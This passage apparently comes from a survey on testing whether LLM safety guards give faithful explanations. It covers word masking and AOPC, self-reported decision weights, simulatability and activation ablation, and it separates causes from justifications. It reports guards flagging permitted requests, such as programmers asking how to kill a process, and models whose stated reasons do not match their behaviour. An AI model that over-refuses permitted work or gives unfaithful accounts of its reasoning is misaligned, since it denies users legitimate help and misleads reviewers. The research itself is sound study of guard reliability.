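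GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels for training. For each prompt, Islam and Surdeanu asked it both why the prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it accepted the correct label and rejected the wrong one, and they kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data".

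*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents the second guard, ARBITER. ARBITER, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, generates arguments for both sides, as LR-GUARD's teacher does, and then outputs a label followed by phrases copied from the prompt.

LEG's developers tested it by masking up to three of the words it had most confidently labelled unsafe. ARBITER's developers deleted the copied phrases and reran the whole process, including the reasoning. The table shows the largest LEG's F1 and ARBITER's average probability of "unsafe". Training and test prompts come from the same collection.

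| Collection | LEG: full prompt | LEG: three words masked | ARBITER: full prompt | ARBITER: one phrase deleted | ARBITER: all phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.8% | 37.8% | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0% | 77.7% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8% | 56.8% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Islam and colleagues call the average fall in probability "comprehensiveness". They calculate it after deleting one, two, three and all of the phrases, then average the four results to get the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC). In the first row, the falls are 0.458, 0.711, 0.783 and 0.808, so the AOPC is 0.690. Across nine combinations of training and test collections, the AOPC ranged from 0.296 to 0.699 and averaged 0.531.

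These results support the claim that the highlighted words affect the verdicts. But neither paper reports what happens when the same number of other words is removed, so some of the effect could come from deleting words at all, whichever words they are. The tests also can't distinguish a guard that responds to particular words from one that responds to the prompt's intent. Without "hack" and "steal personal data", the example prompt is no longer clearly harmful, so a guard that responds to intent should lower its score too. But the LEG test counts a "safe" verdict on the masked prompt as an error.

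The highlighted words may also explain only part of the judgment. On WildGuardMix, ARBITER's average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.56 after every copied phrase was removed, so other parts of the prompts must have contributed. The ARBITER test covers only harmful prompts that the guard flagged correctly, so it doesn't show whether the phrases explain false alarms, the decisions users are most likely to dispute.

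A large fall in F1 when words are masked may even mean that the classifier relies on keywords. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the largest LEG had a false-positive rate of 22.0% when trained on Aegis 2.0, but only 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix. Masking three words lowered F1 more for the Aegis version on all three test collections. The version trained on ToxicChat fits this pattern less well. Its false-positive rate was 11.2%, about half the Aegis version's, but its F1 fell further on two of the collections.

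### Do the highlighted words match what people would choose?

Islam and Surdeanu also measured how well LEG's highlighted words matched GPT-4o-mini's labels. On Aegis 2.0, the largest LEG had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 45.9% for SHAP and 31.7% for LIME, which estimates each word's effect from many randomly shortened versions of a prompt.

This comparison favours LEG, because it learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels, while SHAP and LIME explained a separate classifier that had never seen them. A method that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word would score lower. The labels also agreed only moderately with a human expert, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.44 to 0.55 in samples of 50 prompts per collection. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

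*TRACE* compares the evidence that guards cite with the evidence that annotators marked. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard had a token F1 of 11.7% on prompts, 14.9% on reasoning and 13.7% on final responses, and Octopus scored slightly lower on all three. The low overlap makes the citations less useful to a reviewer looking for the harmful passage. The citations may still be faithful, since a guard may have relied on words that no annotator would choose.

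### Can a model state the factors behind its classifications?

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it judged the text unsafe. To check its answer, researchers need to know what the model actually uses to make that judgment, or at least how it behaves on other inputs.

Sherburn and colleagues gave models labelled examples of a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and asked them to state the rule. For the three rules each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with over 90% accuracy, but it stated none correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can apply a rule reliably without being able to state it.

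In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested more complex decisions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One person, for example, chose between flats according to five features, such as size and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight that never appeared in the training text. The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked the model to report them.

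| Model | Before fine-tuning | After learning the choices | After training on correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the reported and learned weights. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense, as the low correlations before fine-tuning confirm. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained. The same design could test a guard trained to use known weights.

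Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour. A second model sees an answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar case, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

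If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models and seven datasets on health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that gave the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

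Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) included safety-related tasks in *LAMP*, where they asked models to classify a text, state a probability and list the factors behind the decision with a weight for each. They then changed the weights slightly, returned them to the model and asked for a new probability. A weighted sum of the factors explained 21% to 38% of the variation in the stated probabilities for harmless prompts that look harmful, but only 16% to 23% for hate speech. Part of the reason is that probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly change. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the factors caused the decisions, and a model could adjust its stated probability to suit the new weights without having used those factors originally.

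*From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions for different tasks and models.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Changing the input shows that a phrase affects the verdict but doesn't show how the effect passes through the model. A stronger test changes the internal activations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a guard flags film reviews because one direction in a middle layer represents the word "bomb":

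1. Predict the effect before running the test. For example, removing the direction should lower the log-odds by about 3 for reviews containing "bomb", but hardly change them for threats without the word.
2. Remove the direction from the hidden state and let the later layers continue as usual.
3. Measure the change in log-odds on texts that played no part in finding the direction.
4. Repeat the test with random directions of the same size.
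5. Add the direction to harmless texts without the word and check whether the log-odds rise.

The change has to be made before the final layer to reveal much, because the output matrix determines the effect of changing the final hidden state. In the earlier toy case, lowering h₁ by 3 lowers the log-odds by exactly 3. This doesn't explain how the model produced h₁, which could come from a word, the writer's intent or both.

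A successful prediction is good evidence that the direction affects the verdict, but the name "bomb" could still be wrong. The direction might represent explosions or violent language in general, and the test texts might not separate these possibilities. This is the same problem as with guards A and B, but inside the model. Changing the direction may also put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. If removing the direction has no effect, another part of the model may have compensated. The sparse features and hidden reasoning described earlier need the same kind of test before their names or written explanations count as reasons.

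### Causes and justifications

Even a complete account of what caused a verdict may not show a user whether the verdict was right. A justification gives the rule that applies, the part of the text that breaks it and the reason no exception covers the case. When the guard that reacts to the word "bomb" flags a bomb recipe, the word causes the verdict, but the verdict is justified because the policy forbids instructions for making weapons. A guard can also detect the content correctly but give an unjustified verdict, for example by flagging a question about drug doses that the policy allows clinicians to ask.

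Wang and colleagues' policy-grounding test of ConsisGuard examines the justification, while most other tests of explanations check only whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour.

A reviewer handling an appeal against a moderation decision mainly needs the justification for it. The reviewer can compare the text with the policy and uphold or reverse the decision without knowing how the guard reached it. A score of 0.97 doesn't help, because it doesn't identify a rule or a passage. Highlighted words help the reviewer find the passage, but someone still has to explain why it breaks the rule. The GLiGuard paper reports that some of the guard's apparent false alarms were prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft, and argues that the benchmark was wrong to label them safe. Settling such a dispute requires interpreting the policy.

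The cause matters more to the people who maintain the guard. If 200 programmers appeal after it blocks their questions about killing a process, reviewers can read the policy and reverse every decision. But the developers need to know that the guard is reacting to the word "kill" to stop it from blocking more of these questions. The cause also matters when users suspect discrimination, for example because a guard flags a dialect more often than standard English. Each flagged text might break some rule, so only a comparison with equivalent texts in standard English would show whether the dialect raised the scores.
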